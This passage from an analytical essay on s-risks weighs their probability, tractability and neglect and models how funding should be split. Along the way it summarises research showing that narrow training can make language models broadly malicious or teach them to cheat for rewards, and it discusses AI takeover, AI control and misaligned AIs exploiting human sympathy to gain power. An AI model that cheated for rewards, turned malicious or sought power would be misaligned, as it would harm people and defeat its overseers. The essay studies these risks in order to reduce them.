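Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. This conclusion is moderate partly because the worst futures may also be the hardest to change.

### A heavy tail can have many causes

DiGiovanni's case for worst-case work assumes that a fairly small set of factors accounts for much of expected suffering. If mental illness had no main cause, someone who wanted to reduce it might have to choose among separate treatments for many illnesses. S-risks could also lack a main cause, and people who wanted to reduce them might then have to choose among separate interventions.

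Even if the distribution of future suffering has a very heavy tail, the worst outcomes could have many different causes, as Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. In 2007, the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of the country's wealth and the next 4% owned another 27%, which is close to the log-normal distribution with σ = 2. But the richest 1% were about three million people who made their money in many different industries. Likewise, the worst 1% of futures could include cruel dictatorships, wars between AI systems, neglected digital workers and things nobody has thought of.

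In Vinding's most extreme example, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used in a standard collection of American texts. If future suffering were equally concentrated, preventing half of it could still be a broad task, covering 135 different kinds of disaster.

A heavy tail justifies paying less attention to the mildest outcomes. A tax collector with very little time could ignore the poorer 60% of Americans, who owned less than 5% of the wealth. That does not mean the collector should visit only the richest person, especially without knowing who that is. Vinding thinks similar uncertainty about the worst outcomes favours broad efforts, such as research on priorities and building a movement of people who want to reduce suffering, because these could help against many s-risks at once. Baumann agrees that one can believe worst cases dominate without focusing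 on any particular scenario.

### How likely are the worst futures?

The main reason to think s-risks very unlikely is that hardly anyone wants them. Most intelligent agents will use their resources for other things, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued that people pursue what is good more often than what is bad. Gloor worries about s-risks but thinks extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones. A future civilisation would try to bring about the good ones, whereas things must go wrong in very specific ways for the worst to happen. There is also no direct evidence for s-risks, since nothing on that scale has ever happened.

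In the 2017 Center on Long-Term Risk talk, Daniel agreed that people are very unlikely to create an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, but thought that evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first digital minds that can suffer might be unable to use language, so their makers could cause them great suffering without noticing. Conflict can have the same result even if everyone involved dislikes suffering. Daniel illustrated this with an episode of *Black Mirror* in which a copy of a woman's mind refuses to run a smart home. The operator, who wants the copy to obey and doesn't enjoy its suffering, speeds up time for it so that it experiences months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Wars also cause enormous suffering, mostly without sadism.

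The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* adds that there are many separate routes to astronomical suffering. Even if digital minds were impossible, animal farming on a cosmic scale or a permanent totalitarian regime could still occur. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. But the routes may not be independent. If every route required large-scale space settlement, and that had only a 2% chance, the total could not exceed 2%.

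Daniel's boldest claim was that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. People who worry about extinction already expect very powerful AI, and most current theories of mind allow for artificial sentience, so s-risks don't require any further technology. Daniel thought anyone who worries about only one of these risks should have to explain why.

One explanation is that an s-risk from AI requires more things to happen than an AI takeover does. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of taking over, digital minds have a 50% chance of being able to suffer, and an AI in control would then have a 20% chance of creating vast numbers of miserable ones. The probability of all three is 1%, a tenth of the chance of takeover. Futures in which humans keep control, with a 90% chance of occurring, could add another 0.9% if they have a 2% chance of leading to the same result when digital minds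 can suffer. These figures are invented, but they show how an s-risk could be several times less likely than an AI takeover without being negligible.

DiGiovanni considers the *worst* s-risks much less likely than human extinction. This does not contradict Daniel, because s-risks also include much milder futures, especially under the older, absolute definition. A probability for "an s-risk" therefore means little without a statement of how much suffering it involves.

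Intuition is not a reliable guide either. Daniel warned that people tend to judge an event's probability by how easily they can recall an example, and there are no examples of s-risks to recall. In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor also blame optimism bias, the tendency to expect too many good events and too few bad ones. These biases are reasons to distrust a feeling that s-risks are impossible, but they do not indicate how likely s-risks are.

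### Published estimates

There is no known well-supported estimate of the probability of an s-risk. Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2020, lists dozens of figures for extinction and other catastrophes but none for s-risks. Even the figures for AI range from 0.05% to 50%, partly because they measure different things. One contributor, Paul Christiano, said that his numbers were "very made up" and would be different if someone asked him again.

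Two newer surveys asked about AI catastrophes but did not measure suffering. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, 38% of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. Extinction might involve relatively little suffering, and digital minds could suffer in astronomical numbers without any human dying or losing money.

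A reader asked for rough probabilities for the bad futures in the 2018 analysis, but Gloor knew of no principled estimates. Gloor also doubted that such estimates would settle many disagreements, because people with different values need different probabilities before they act. In a simple model, preventing a future with *S* units of suffering and no happiness is worth *pwS*, where *p* is its probability and *w* is the suffering weight. Someone with *w* = 1,000 can justify the same effort at a thousandth of the probability that a classical utilitarian (*w* = 1) needs.

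### Is the argument a Pascal's mugging?

Without a reliable estimate of the probability, defenders of worst-case work may seem to rely on the size of the stakes alone. The wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that illustrates this worry. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless a passer-by hands over five dollars. The passer-by hardly believes the threat, but if the number is large enough, the expected number of deaths from refusing still seems to justify paying. A theory that implies that the passer-by should pay is probably mistaken.

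One reply to the mugger is that the opposite threat is just as credible. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) develops a "many muggers" response modelled on an objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of heaven is worth the effort, and critics answered that a different god might punish them for it. Daniel used similar reasoning to deny that the case for preventing s-risks is a Pascal's wager. He argued that one ancient book gives little reason to think one kind of hell more likely than another, but concern about s-risks draws on scientific theories and knowledge of how people behave. In an interview for Sentientism, Baumann also rejected the comparison to a mugging and asked why it should be crazy to expect something like factory farming on a larger scale.

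However, a mugger can use respectable evidence too. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes one who exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. An argument with a scientific basis therefore still faces the objection if its probabilities are tiny.

*Non-Negligible* acknowledges that any cutoff for a negligible probability, whether one in a million or one in a trillion, is somewhat arbitrary, and that nobody can calculate the probability of an s-risk precisely. But it argues that treating this probability as negligible is unreasonable, given the many possible routes to an s-risk, the historical precedents, advancing technology and the potential size of future populations. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of about one in a million, so risks at least that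 likely should not raise the worry that they are too improbable to act on.

This test depends on the chance that one person's effort makes a difference, which is much smaller than the chance of an s-risk. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 1%, and 1,000 people working on it could together reduce it by a tenth. On average, each of them would lower the probability by one in a million, which meets Lewis's standard. If the chance were instead one in 10,000 and their work reduced it by only a thousandth, each person would lower it by one in ten billion, which looks much more like paying the mugger.

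Focusing on worst cases may also lead a person to pursue ever rarer and more terrible ones. Under the log-normal model, whether this is justified depends on σ. With σ = 3, the worst 1% of futures holds 75% of expected suffering, but the worst one in a million holds only about 4%, so there is little reason to concentrate on them. With σ = 5, the worst one in a million holds about 60%. Under a Pareto distribution with an index of 1 or less, expected suffering is infinite, and the futures worse than any given threshold outweigh all the others, however rare they are. Someone whose model implies this has to reject the model, limit how much the worst outcomes can count, or ignore probabilities below some cutoff.

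## Can anyone predictably reduce these risks now?

The argument's fourth premise includes the claim that people alive now can influence the worst outcomes. To do so, they need to find actions with lasting effects and be able to tell whether those effects are good.

### Avoiding disaster may be easier than reaching utopia

An excellent future probably needs many conditions to hold at once, whereas DiGiovanni's guide suggests that a massive increase in suffering may be fairly simple to prevent. If a utopia requires ten things to go right, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that all ten do is 0.8^10, or about 11%. A disaster may also depend on a series of events, but people can prevent it by stopping any one of them. For example, for a threat between AI systems to cause vast suffering, one system has to make the threat, the other has to refuse to give in, and the first has to carry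 it out.

Preventing s-risks may also require less than full AI alignment. Many researchers think that bringing the risk of misalignment close to zero would require fundamental changes in how companies build AI, such as far better methods for interpreting large neural networks, but coarser control might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. An AI with the wrong goals would pose much less s-risk if it were not spiteful and not inclined to carry out threats. Malevolent humans may be even easier to guard against, because people understand each other better than they understand advanced AI.

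DiGiovanni says this holds only if the partial problem is difficult or obscure enough that AI companies would not solve it anyway. Breaking one link also blocks only one route to disaster, and there may be many. An outcome that is easy to avoid may not be easy to make less likely. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, the world avoids it 99 times out of 100 without special effort, and the remaining case may be the one where every obvious precaution has failed. DiGiovanni considers it unclear whether s-risks are more tractable than other long-term problems.

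### Steering without feedback

During the EA Forum's debate week, David Manheim (2025) argued in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that improving the futures in which humanity survives is much harder than making survival more likely. People know the likely causes of extinction and have some idea how to prevent them, at least by not creating them. The futures that follow survival are open-ended. Societies are so complex that most attempts to improve them would probably help in some futures and do harm in others, and nobody knows how likely each future is. There is also little precedent, because no one has deliberately guided a complex civilisation over thousands of years.

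Nick Laing replied with a list of movements that deliberately changed the future, including those for the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage and free HIV treatment. They worked by winning concrete changes in law and custom at the time, and those improvements outlasted the campaigns. But the campaigners could see whether the law had changed, while someone who tries to prevent an s-risk in the distant future will never find out whether they succeeded.

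Tyler John, another participant in that week's symposium, replied more directly that if people build AI agents with stable, well-understood goals and no serious rivals, those agents will determine what happens across the reachable universe. Whoever shapes their goals can therefore predictably influence the far future, on John's account. Manheim answered that this assumes success at AI alignment, which most people would consider closer to preventing existential risk. Manheim added that without much more progress on alignment, building such agents would almost certainly lead to human extinction.

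Worst-case work shares something with both tasks Manheim compares. As in extinction prevention, researchers can start with a specific event, such as an AI system carrying out a threat, and look for ways to prevent it. But since no s-risk has occurred, nobody can count how often a precaution has worked. Extinction prevention has a similar difficulty. Nuño Sempere pointed out that, according to the review of extinction risks Manheim cited, human extinction would take historically very improbable or unprecedented events. Manheim replied that the review still identifies human-made risks as the ones that matter most.

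### Consequences nobody has thought of

Philosophers call a person clueless about an action if they cannot say whether its long-run effects are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, attributes much of this to "unawareness". Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone. Others have, but only under vague descriptions such as "misaligned AI takes over", which cover very different worlds. DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

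1. To prefer action A to action B for the sake of everyone affected, one needs a reason to expect that an ideal version of oneself, able to weigh every consequence, would rate A higher.
2. If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no reason to expect A to come out higher than B, lower, or equal.
3. For any two actions, our understanding of their consequences across the whole universe is that coarse.

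It follows that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on these grounds.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) applies this to AI control, meaning measures that stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. Research on control could prevent a takeover, but it could also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from better projects. DiGiovanni's deliberately wild guess is that working on control changes the chance that AI takes over and settles space by somewhere between −2 and +1 percentage points.

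Suppose that a takeover would lead to 10 more units of suffering than the alternative. The research could then do anything from adding 0.1 units of expected suffering to removing 0.2. If the research has no effect on happiness, someone with suffering weight *w* values it at between −0.1*w* and 0.2*w*. The range is −0.1 to 0.2 for a classical utilitarian and −100 to 200 for someone with *w* = 1,000, so the research's value could be negative or positive at every weight.

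DiGiovanni objects to acting on the midpoint of the range, 0.05*w*, because the evidence gives no reason to pick this number over many others. DiGiovanni counts one option as better than another only if it is better under every reasonable choice of numbers.

If this is right, worst-case work loses its main advantage. Almost everyone agrees that less suffering is better, but if nobody can tell whether a project reduces suffering, the project is not sign-robust on any view that judges actions by their total consequences. The same doubt applies to doing nothing, preventing extinction and giving to a health charity, so the argument gives no reason to prefer any of those instead. People would have to choose for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, which DiGiovanni thinks still matter.

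### Is the doubt really that deep?

One could argue, much as Kruus does about the far future, that unknown good and bad consequences should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that discovering another consequence would upset this balance. For example, someone advocating for the welfare of digital minds might realise that misaligned AIs could exploit human sympathy to gain power. This should affect how many other hidden drawbacks they expect, but nobody knows by how much. The consequences people have thought of may also be a biased sample, because those eager to act tend to think of benefits, and everyone is more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting.

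Other critics say that people's intuitions about what helps are surely slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to act on. DiGiovanni answers that no one has direct evidence that these intuitions beat chance for effects on a cosmic scale. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to civilisations run by superhuman AI.

*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a competition for critiques of the argument, asks how well a person must understand a decision to trust a best guess about it. The essay argues that trusting a best guess can be justified in at least some contrived cases. DiGiovanni proposes that understanding is too coarse when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details.

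The calculation about AI control fails this test only because its range includes zero. If the range ran from −2 to −0.5 percentage points, the research would reduce the chance of takeover on every estimate in it. DiGiovanni says the numbers come "out of thin air", so they illustrate the problem but cannot show that real projects have it. The case for a range that includes zero therefore needs other evidence, chiefly how often altruists have discovered that something they thought helpful might do harm. That record is a good reason for caution, but it is less clear that it makes every project's effect on suffering impossible to judge.

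What people should do also depends on which premise they reject. According to DiGiovanni, those who think they may ignore effects they are clueless about should arguably turn to helping people and animals in the near term. Those who trust their best guesses about everything should include even very strange considerations in those guesses. Others may accept the first two premises but think a few cautious steps, such as saving money until the situation is clearer, avoid the problem. They should take those steps instead of funding more ambitious projects.

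### Acting before something becomes permanent

Lock-in is the usual answer to doubts about predicting the far future. If each century brings a 50% chance that events will wipe out or reverse the effect of something done today, that effect has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten centuries. But if the world enters a lasting state 20 years from now, an altruist only has to foresee those 20 years and know which lasting states are worse.

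DiGiovanni thinks both tasks are harder than they look, and distinguishes two ways an intervention can fail. First, the intended outcome may not be better than the alternative. For example, it is hard to say whether humans or misaligned AIs would cause more suffering if they settled space, because each scenario covers so many possibilities. Second, even if the outcome is better, trying to bring it about may make it less likely or have side effects that do more harm.

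People trying to prevent worst-case futures can tell relatively easily which outcomes are worse. A future in which AI systems torture hostages contains more suffering than the same future without the torture, and one can know this without knowing much else about either. Predicting the effects of an intervention is still a problem. A treaty between AI companies that makes one kind of conflict less likely might encourage governments to allow powerful AI sooner. Focusing on lock-in shortens the forecast altruists must make, but it assumes that people can forecast even 20 years of AI development well enough to choose actions that help.

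### Leaving decisions to better-informed people

People could help their successors reduce s-risks instead of acting on the risks directly. DiGiovanni's guide recommends writing detailed studies of what makes s-risks more likely, learning fields such as game theory and machine learning, and building norms of cooperation that keep the effort going. Later generations will know more about the dangers and can drop ideas that turn out to be wrong.

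This works only if the successors keep the same aims, gain some influence and have time to use it. The last condition conflicts with the reply based on lock-in, because the sooner something becomes permanent, the less time anyone will have to learn. Building a movement can also backfire by drawing attention to dangerous ideas. In the later essays on unawareness, DiGiovanni doubts that even quiet research or saving money is clearly good. Saving money can mean missing an opportunity that may never return, and today's research may fix people's attention on the wrong strategies. These effects may well be small, but the argument holds only if there is reason to think they are smaller than the benefits.

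### Narrow measures, broad measures and proxies

A targeted measure blocks a particular route to disaster. Coordination between AI companies, for example, could help with two problems. Companies in a race have little reason to pay for precautions against unlikely disasters, because those precautions do not improve a system's average performance. If the companies train their systems separately, the systems may also end up with incompatible standards for a fair deal. A broad measure, such as making political institutions more stable, is meant to help in many situations, including unforeseen ones.

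Suppose that a targeted measure removes 5 units of suffering in a scenario with a 10% chance and does nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 units on average. A broad measure that removes 2 units in 70% of scenarios and adds 3 in the other 30% is also worth 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. If the first scenario has only a 2% chance, the targeted measure's value falls to 0.1. If the broad measure backfires in 40% of scenarios, its value falls to zero. The choice between them therefore depends on how much we trust our prediction of how a disaster would happen and our assumption that broad measures rarely backfire. DiGiovanni's guide does not rank the two approaches overall.

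Proxies can supply some of the missing feedback. Researchers can't measure suffering a million years from now, but they can measure how often an AI model makes cruel threats or how hostile a country's political parties are to one another. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure to prevent heart attacks. Several risk factors together may be far more dangerous than any one alone, which suggests keeping them all within safe limits instead of trying to eliminate one.

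Researchers can use a proxy to check whether they have changed an AI model's behaviour, but they have to assume that this behaviour is connected to s-risks. Doctors know that high blood pressure matters because they have followed many patients and seen who had heart attacks. Researchers have no similar data on which civilisations caused astronomical suffering.

### Good moves in an unpredictable game

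In *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies*, Vinding (2022) uses chess to argue that one can know what to do without knowing what will happen. A player cannot predict the course of a game but still knows not to lose pieces without good reason. Similarly, politicians can plan campaigns and engineers can manage large projects without foreseeing every difficulty. Besides movement building, Vinding recommends promoting concern for suffering and making society more willing to compromise.

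Vinding is right that uncertainty about strategies does not follow from uncertainty about outcomes. But chess players know what counts as winning and have learned from a huge number of finished games that losing pieces is bad, whereas nobody has seen how even one attempt to shape the far future ends. Vinding accepts that uncertainty about strategies grows as aims become broader, but suggests that it remains smaller than uncertainty about outcomes. Even if it is much smaller, it can still leave people unable to say whether a strategy helps or harms. Promoting cooperation seems the safest of the three recommendations, since people with almost any aims have reason to welcome it.

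### Training AI without making it malicious

The Center on Long-Term Risk's recent research is an example of what tractable work might look like in practice. At the start of 2025, its *2025 Plans* listed three candidates for its main experimental programme: the personas, or characters, that AI models develop; how models behave in long interactions with each other; and the use of AI for strategy research. The Center chose personas because it regards malicious ones as an especially worrying failure of alignment.

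As described earlier, training a language model on something narrow, like insecure code, can make it behave maliciously in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found an easy way to limit this. They add an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards.

They first tried this on a harmless trait. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. When they gave it ordinary English prompts, it replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples. When they removed the instruction after training, the model reliably replied in French.

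They then trained models on three kinds of data that cause broader misalignment: insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented the broader misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. According to the researchers, the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its overall character.

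The protection is incomplete. Some later instructions about writing code could bring the misalignment back, and the models very occasionally gave misaligned answers even without such instructions. Prompts that mentioned malice also worked better than those that mentioned only being evil. Tan and colleagues tested only training on example answers. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, researchers at Anthropic found that the technique also keeps models from learning to cheat for rewards and from becoming misaligned as a result.

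This is good evidence that a small group can find ways to influence an AI model's character and that large companies will take an interest. It is only indirect evidence that such a group can reduce s-risks, which would depend on whether the effect lasts in far more capable systems.

### How a safe Pareto improvement works

The Center's other main programme concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that benefit every party. Suppose Alice wants Bob to leave a local market, which would earn her $300 and cost him $300. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would cost Bob $400 in lost business. An AI agent bargains for Bob and gives in to such threats 60% of the time. When it refuses, Alice carries out the threat.

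Bob now gives his agent a surrogate goal, to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will still give in 60% of the time.

| | Agent gives in (60%) | Agent refuses (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, threatening advertisements | +$300 | −$100 | +$140 |
| Alice, threatening to burn money | +$300 | −$100 | +$140 |
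| Bob, if she threatens advertisements | −$300 | −$400 | −$340 |
| Bob, if she threatens to burn money | −$300 | $0 | −$180 |

Alice does as well as before, and Bob does $160 better. Bob benefits unless the agent is certain to give in, so nobody has to know how often it would. If the original threat were to create suffering minds, the change would spare them.

The change works only if the agent responds to both threats alike. If it responded more strongly to the threat to burn money, Alice would win more often at Bob's expense. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat unless Bob makes his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one.

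*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can behave like Bob's agent. The Center paid for part of the work. The team used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Depending on the version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours or to burn as much of its own money as spreading them would cost. Other versions contained pointless threats, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in.

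They compared three main methods. The simplest explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one. Another trained a model to respond to money-burning threats as it had responded to ordinary ones. The third used three separate prompts to detect a threat to burn money, translate it into an ordinary threat, and decide how to respond. The last of these prompts didn't mention surrogate goals.

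Training matched the models' ordinary responses best, the three-prompt method did almost as well, and the simple explanation did much worse. The team also used 1,216 scenarios without such threats to check whether the models had started to care about burning money in general. An agent that did might waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The three-prompt method changed the models' choices by at most 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9 points, and the simple explanation changed them by more than 10 if the model could not reason step by step first.

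The experiment shows that developers can give a model a surrogate goal with few side effects, at least in simple cases. It used old models, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones until the researchers told them not to. Nobody played the rival, so the experiment did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

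### When is it safe to intervene?

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls safe Pareto improvements an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict, because they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about what is fair. They are perhaps the best example of a targeted measure with few side effects. The recommendation is notable because DiGiovanni has also argued that nobody can justify preferring any action on impartial grounds.

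AI systems may still fail to adopt safe Pareto improvements. Two systems might each commit to demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done, and such commitments could rule out a later agreement. People could also promote the idea in a way that gives others less reason to accept it. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February 2026 on how AI companies could make safe Pareto improvements more likely. Outside participants stressed the need to clarify the underlying concepts and to test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center published its new research agenda two months later.

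A third programme, called strategic readiness, tries to check whether the Center's own projects could backfire and looks for events that would signal that it is time to act. The Center has published a memo on what makes an intervention robust but has kept much of its other research private, so outsiders cannot check how well this work answers the doubts about unintended consequences.

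## How neglected the work is and how far AI safety resources should shift

Roughly 14 people work full-time at the two main organisations devoted to s-risks, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering. Low staff numbers like these are the main evidence that the work is neglected. When few people work on a problem, they probably haven't tried some of the best ways to reduce it, so an extra person or dollar can achieve a lot. But about a thousand other people work on AI safety, and much of what they do may lower the same risks.

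### Work done under the name of s-risk

In late 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, six of them researchers. The Center also had four research affiliates and took on eight summer fellows that year.

The Center on Long-Term Risk used to be larger. Its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales lists 17 employees and spending of £2.36m for 2024. Its *2025 Budget* allowed for expenses of about £1.5m, but this excludes a separate fund for grants, so the two figures are not quite comparable. For 2026, it sought the remaining $400,000 of its budget. It wanted to hire up to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, pay for computing, and keep a year's spending in reserve.

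The other organisation is much smaller. In a fundraising post, the Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) put its past budgets at around $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. It had seven people, equivalent to about five full-time staff. When a reader asked how seven people could live on so little, a co-founder replied that many of them were part-time, pay was moderate, and one founder did not need a regular salary. Its budget therefore understates how much work it does.

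By one estimate, about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on governance and other non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, spent about £139,000 ($185,000) per employee in 2024, according to its accounts. At that rate, 1,100 people would cost very roughly $200m a year. The true figure may be much higher, because AI companies pay far more than charities.

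| | People | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 9 staff (2026) | About $2m (2025) |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | About 5 full-time equivalents (2025) | At least $0.2m (2026) |
| AI safety as a whole | About 1,100 full-time equivalents (2025) | Perhaps $200m or more |

On this count, s-risk work has about 1% of the people and at most about 1% of the money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36m grant to the non-profit Redwood Research, enough to fund both s-risk organisations for about 16 years.

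### Work that lowers the same risks under other names

DiGiovanni gives neglect as a practical reason to work on reducing s-risks, but concedes that the neglect may be overstated. If the best ways to reduce s-risks also serve other goals, people with those goals may already be pursuing them. For example, reducing political polarisation arguably makes s-risks less likely, but most people who work on it simply want governments to function better.

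A broad count would include much of AI safety: alignment, research on cooperation between AI systems, protection for digital minds, and efforts to stop anyone from using AI to seize power. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, asked for $3.9m in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to expand its work on AI-enabled coups, investigate areas such as digital rights and space governance, and bring more people into the field. That is nearly twice the combined budget of the two s-risk organisations, and coups, digital rights and space governance all bear on s-risks.

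The boundary between the two counts is also blurred. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute helped pay for the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on whether training can make AI systems spiteful. The Center also contributed to the discovery that training a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly malicious, which OpenAI, Anthropic and many others then studied. A narrow count leaves out these companies' follow-up research.

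How much this matters depends on how useful ordinary AI safety work is against s-risks. If the average person in the field does a tenth as much against them as a specialist, the field's 1,100 people do as much as 110 specialists. Hiring 14 more specialists would then double the effort against s-risks if we count only specialists' work, but add only about 11% if we also count the rest of the field's.

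The broad count can also overstate how many people are helping, because some alignment work might make suffering worse, as the discussion of near misses showed. It should include only people whose work is known to help.

In reply to the charge of overstatement, DiGiovanni argues that people with other goals would probably not think of some measures against s-risks, or would not consider them worth the trouble. Someone who wants humans to stay in control sees every AI takeover as a failure and has little reason to study whether the AI that takes over will be cruel or merely indifferent, but the difference could be enormous to someone concerned about suffering. Gloor adds that such work can be worthwhile even for a person who has almost given up on alignment.

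This reply seems right, but it means that neglect has to be judged separately for each measure. Research on stopping coups may greatly reduce s-risks without being very neglected, because many people have good reasons to fund it, while work on surrogate goals may be extremely neglected. How neglected a measure is can also change quickly. Once large companies began studying malicious personas in their own models, the Center on Long-Term Risk could no longer assume that nobody else would do the work.

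### Why a small budget can have high returns

A donor deciding where to give needs to know the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would achieve, rather than the average return on all the money spent so far. The two can differ greatly. For example, a town's first fire engine may save dozens of lives, while its fiftieth sits unused most of the time.

According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the first $100,000 would let the organization keep its key staff, and a second $100,000 would expand its introductory fellowship and events. If it has ordered these priorities correctly, the first $100,000 would do more good than the second.

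Economists often represent diminishing returns with a logarithm. If spending *x* on some kind of work has value *a* ln *x*, each doubling of the budget adds the same value, in proportion to *a*, and the next dollar is worth *a*/*x*.

Suppose that s-risk work has a weight of 0.1 and a budget of $2.2m, and mainstream AI safety work has a weight of 0.9 and a budget of $200m. The next million dollars is worth about 0.1/2.2 = 0.045 in s-risk work and 0.9/200 = 0.0045 in mainstream work. Doubling mainstream work is nine times as valuable as doubling s-risk work, but the next dollar does about ten times as much good in s-risk work because its budget is so much smaller.

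But a logarithmic model of returns can be misleading for very small budgets. It implies that the first dollar in any field is almost infinitely valuable, even if the field isn't worth funding. Returns can also rise at first, since two researchers who criticise each other's work may achieve more than twice as much as one working alone. In a small organisation, one departure can set back much of the work. The Center on Long-Term Risk lost its executive director in January 2025 and one of the two successors in August, and after several departures it cut back its community building. More money might have made it more resilient, but money alone cannot replace someone who understands the subject.

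Neglect may also be a bad sign, because others may have looked into s-risks and found nothing useful to do. Gloor admits that the field began in an unusual way, as people with suffering-focused values chose it because the possible suffering was so vast, not because s-risks seemed especially likely or easy to prevent. But if few altruists give suffering very high priority, few will work on s-risks even when good opportunities exist. Both explanations are probably partly true, so neglect is some reason to work on s-risks, but a weaker one than it would seem from the raw numbers.

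### Dividing a budget

The same model gives an ideal division of the whole budget. If a fraction *x* goes to s-risk work and the rest to mainstream work, the total value is, apart from a constant,

0.1 ln *x* + 0.9 ln(1 − *x*).

At the best split, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so the next dollar has to be worth the same in both places:

0.1/*x* = 0.9/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.1.

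The best split is therefore 10% and 90%, the same as the weights. Someone might choose these weights because they give suffering-focused views a tenth of the votes in their moral parliament, or because they have compared how much each kind of work could achieve. Broad agreement that preventing s-risks is good is not enough to determine the weights.

Now suppose that mainstream work already delivers part of the protection. Let *s* be the amount that a mainstream dollar does against s-risks, as a fraction of what a dollar of s-risk work does. The first term becomes 0.1 ln[*x* + *s*(1 − *x*)], and the best share falls to

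*x* = 0.1 − 0.9*s*/(1 − *s*),

or to zero if this is negative. The table applies the model to a total of $200m.

| Assumption | Best share for s-risk work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 10% | $20m |
| A mainstream dollar does 5% as much against s-risks | 5.3% | $11m |
| A mainstream dollar does 10% as much, or more | 0% | $0 |
| A mainstream dollar does 5% as much, and an s-risk dollar does half as much for mainstream goals as a mainstream dollar | 15% | $31m |
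| No overlap, but s-risk work is ten times less tractable | 1.1% | $2.2m |

Even a modest overlap can eliminate the case for separate s-risk funding. If each mainstream dollar does a tenth as much against s-risks as a dollar of dedicated work, the 90% of the budget that goes to mainstream work already provides nearly as much protection as the other 10% was meant to buy. But the model assumes that all protection is interchangeable, and more research on coups can't replace a missing surrogate goal. If a measure would not happen without dedicated funding, *s* is close to zero for that measure, and the first dollars spent on it are still valuable.

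Overlap can also raise the share, because research such as that on malicious personas is useful to anyone who wants well-behaved AI, whatever they think about s-risks. In the fourth row, this kind of benefit outweighs the protection that mainstream work already provides.

In the last row, "ten times less tractable" means that doubling the work achieves a tenth as much, so the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the best share is 0.01/0.91. This equals what the two organisations spend now. The match is accidental because the weights are invented, but it shows that someone can take s-risks seriously and still consider the present division about right. If "less tractable" instead meant that each s-risk project cost ten times as much, a doubled budget would still pay for twice as many projects, and the best share in this model would stay at 10%.

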